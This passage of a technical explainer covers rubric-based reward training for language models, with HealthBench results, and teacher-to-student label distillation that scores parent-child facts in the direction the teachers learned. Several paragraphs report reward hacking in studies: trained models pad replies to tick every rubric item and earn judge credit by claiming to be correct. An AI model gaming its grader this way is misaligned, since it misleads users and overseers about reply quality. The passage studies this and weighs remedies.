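A verifiable reward is the special case with one criterion. Gunjal and colleagues also tried having the judge read the rubric but give one overall rating from 1 to 10, and this version did best overall. The table compares models trained this way with models trained on ratings alone. HealthBench tests replies to medical conversations.

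| Reward during training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Overall rating | 23.9% |
| Overall rating, with a reference answer to compare | 31.7% |
| Overall rating, guided by a rubric written without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Overall rating, guided by a rubric written from a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Overall rating, guided by a rubric written by people | 34.8% |

A reference answer and a rubric each added about 8 points, and a rubric based on a reference answer added 12. HealthBench grades replies with rubrics written by doctors, so it may favour models trained to satisfy rubrics. Rubric training also helped on multiple-choice science questions, but the relative gain over plain ratings was at most 7%.

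A rubric creates a new format gap, because a reply can satisfy every item and still be worse than one that misses an item. Suppose somebody asks about a mild headache, and the rubric lists rest, water, painkillers and when to see a doctor. A short, sensible reply that omits water scores 75%. A reply that covers all four but also lists twenty frightening diseases scores 100%, because no item penalizes the diseases.

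*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows this happening to a model trained on medical rubrics with a strong judge. When GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 compared replies using the rubrics, they preferred the trained model to the original on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubrics, judges preferred the original on 78.4%. In science, where the results were closest, the trained model won 37.6% of comparisons without rubrics.

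*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) shows that the choice of criteria can determine whether a model's score rises or falls after training. Training raised a model's score for covering the required content by 5 points but lowered its score for appropriateness by 28 points, to less than half its starting value. The same judge gave both scores to the same replies, so a difference between judges can't explain the result. Two other language models compared the replies without a rubric, and both preferred the untrained model overall. However, they disagreed on science, and both preferred the trained model in dialogue and writing.

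Judges can also tick items that a reply hasn't satisfied. *OPD Before RL* (2026) reports replies that earned credit by claiming to be correct. Under the original scoring, all replies to a prompt often received full marks, so the scores couldn't be used to distinguish them. The researchers told the judge to quote the supporting text for each content item, which addresses false ticks but can't reveal an item missing from the rubric.

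Other remedies change how training uses the list. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) removes some criteria at random at every step, so the policy can't tailor its replies to one fixed list. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) treats the pattern of ticks as evidence of a reply's overall quality instead of adding up points. It scored 1.7 points higher on average than standard training, and it needs fewer judge requests, which otherwise increase with the number of criteria. *RubricArmor* (2026) instead repairs rubrics before training, so it seems best placed to catch a missing item.

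Easy items may also improve first. *Autorubric* (2026) describes a training run in which a model improved most on style, phrasing and format but still failed some factual criteria. The judging cost only about $12, but the run used just 402 prompts, and the average rubric score began to fall after the third pass through them.

### Asking in the direction a model knows

A narrower question can also produce better labels than the question the model must answer. Language models often learn a fact in only one direction. For example, a model may correctly name a singer's mother but fail to name the singer when asked for the mother's child.

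Seo, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Directional Verification*, used this difference to train small "student" models to name the child of a given parent, with labels from larger "teacher" models. They collected about 19 candidate names for each parent, then scored each candidate by how likely the teachers were to complete "[candidate]'s parent is" with the parent's name. The candidate with the highest average score became the training label.

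These labels were right 90.7% of the time. The researchers also scored the same candidates in the requested direction, by measuring how likely each name was to follow "[parent]'s child is". After they corrected for names that are common anyway, those labels were right 75.2% of the time. Students trained on the first set of labels scored 78.0%, and students trained on the second scored 63.3%. On a second set of facts, which the researchers hadn't filtered by what a teacher knew, the more accurate labels raised accuracy by 13 to 15 points.

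One query asked for a child of the Mexican actress Susana Dosamantes. Scoring from parent to child, as the query did, ranked Diego Luna first, a name to which the teachers assigned a higher probability in general than the correct one. Correcting for that general probability put a less probable name first, Odiseo Bichir, which was also wrong. Scoring from child to parent, the direction the teachers had learned, ranked the correct answer, Paulina Rubio, first. This method compares probabilities for the same parent's name every time, so a candidate gains nothing directly from having a common name.

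The format gap did little harm for two reasons. The candidate list contained a right answer for 97% of the questions, so the teachers only had to recognize it. The check also implied the answer, because if Dosamantes is Rubio's parent, Rubio must be Dosamantes's child.

Results were worse when the teachers had to find candidates in the full list of names, which made those conditions harder to meet. The candidates included a right answer for 81% of the questions, and the labels were right 66% of the time. That was still far better than the 39% from scoring in the requested direction.

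The best direction also depends on the facts. Nearly all the results above concern children with English Wikipedia articles. When the researchers chose well-known parents whose children had no article, the sentence beginning with the parent worked better. Developers therefore need a way to tell which direction works better for a given teacher and set of facts. Scoring also takes a separate call for each candidate, so long lists require many calls. And the students were tested on questions they had trained on, so the experiment shows that they learned the better labels, but not that they learned to reverse new facts.

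### When is a narrow check enough?

Directional verification worked for reasons that apply to other tasks. A narrow check can replace the asked question when it meets these conditions:

- **A right answer gets proposed.** No check can select an answer that nobody put forward.
- **Passing the check implies a good answer to the asked question.** Being one acceptable label doesn't make it the best label, and satisfying every item on a rubric doesn't make a good reply.
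- **The checker is reliable.** People compare two replies more accurately than they score them, which is a good reason to ask for comparisons when only the ranking matters.
- **The loss claims no more than the answer established.** This often requires knowing how somebody chose the question.

Sudoku meets all of these conditions if the solver is good enough to produce some correct grids. A program checks that the printed digits are unchanged and that each of the 27 rows, columns and boxes contains every digit once. These checks define the task, so any grid that passes is a solution, and the program doesn't make mistakes. If a grid fails, training should treat only that grid as wrong.

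If annotators check only whether a company's annual report supports each sentence of a summary, they can pass a summary that leaves out the company's looming bankruptcy. This can happen even though they can do the check fairly reliably and a good summary may well be among the candidates. Adding "mentions the risk of bankruptcy" to the checklist would fix this case, but the next report will have a different main point. Somebody has to read each report to know what its summary must include, and avoiding that work was much of the reason for using a narrow check.
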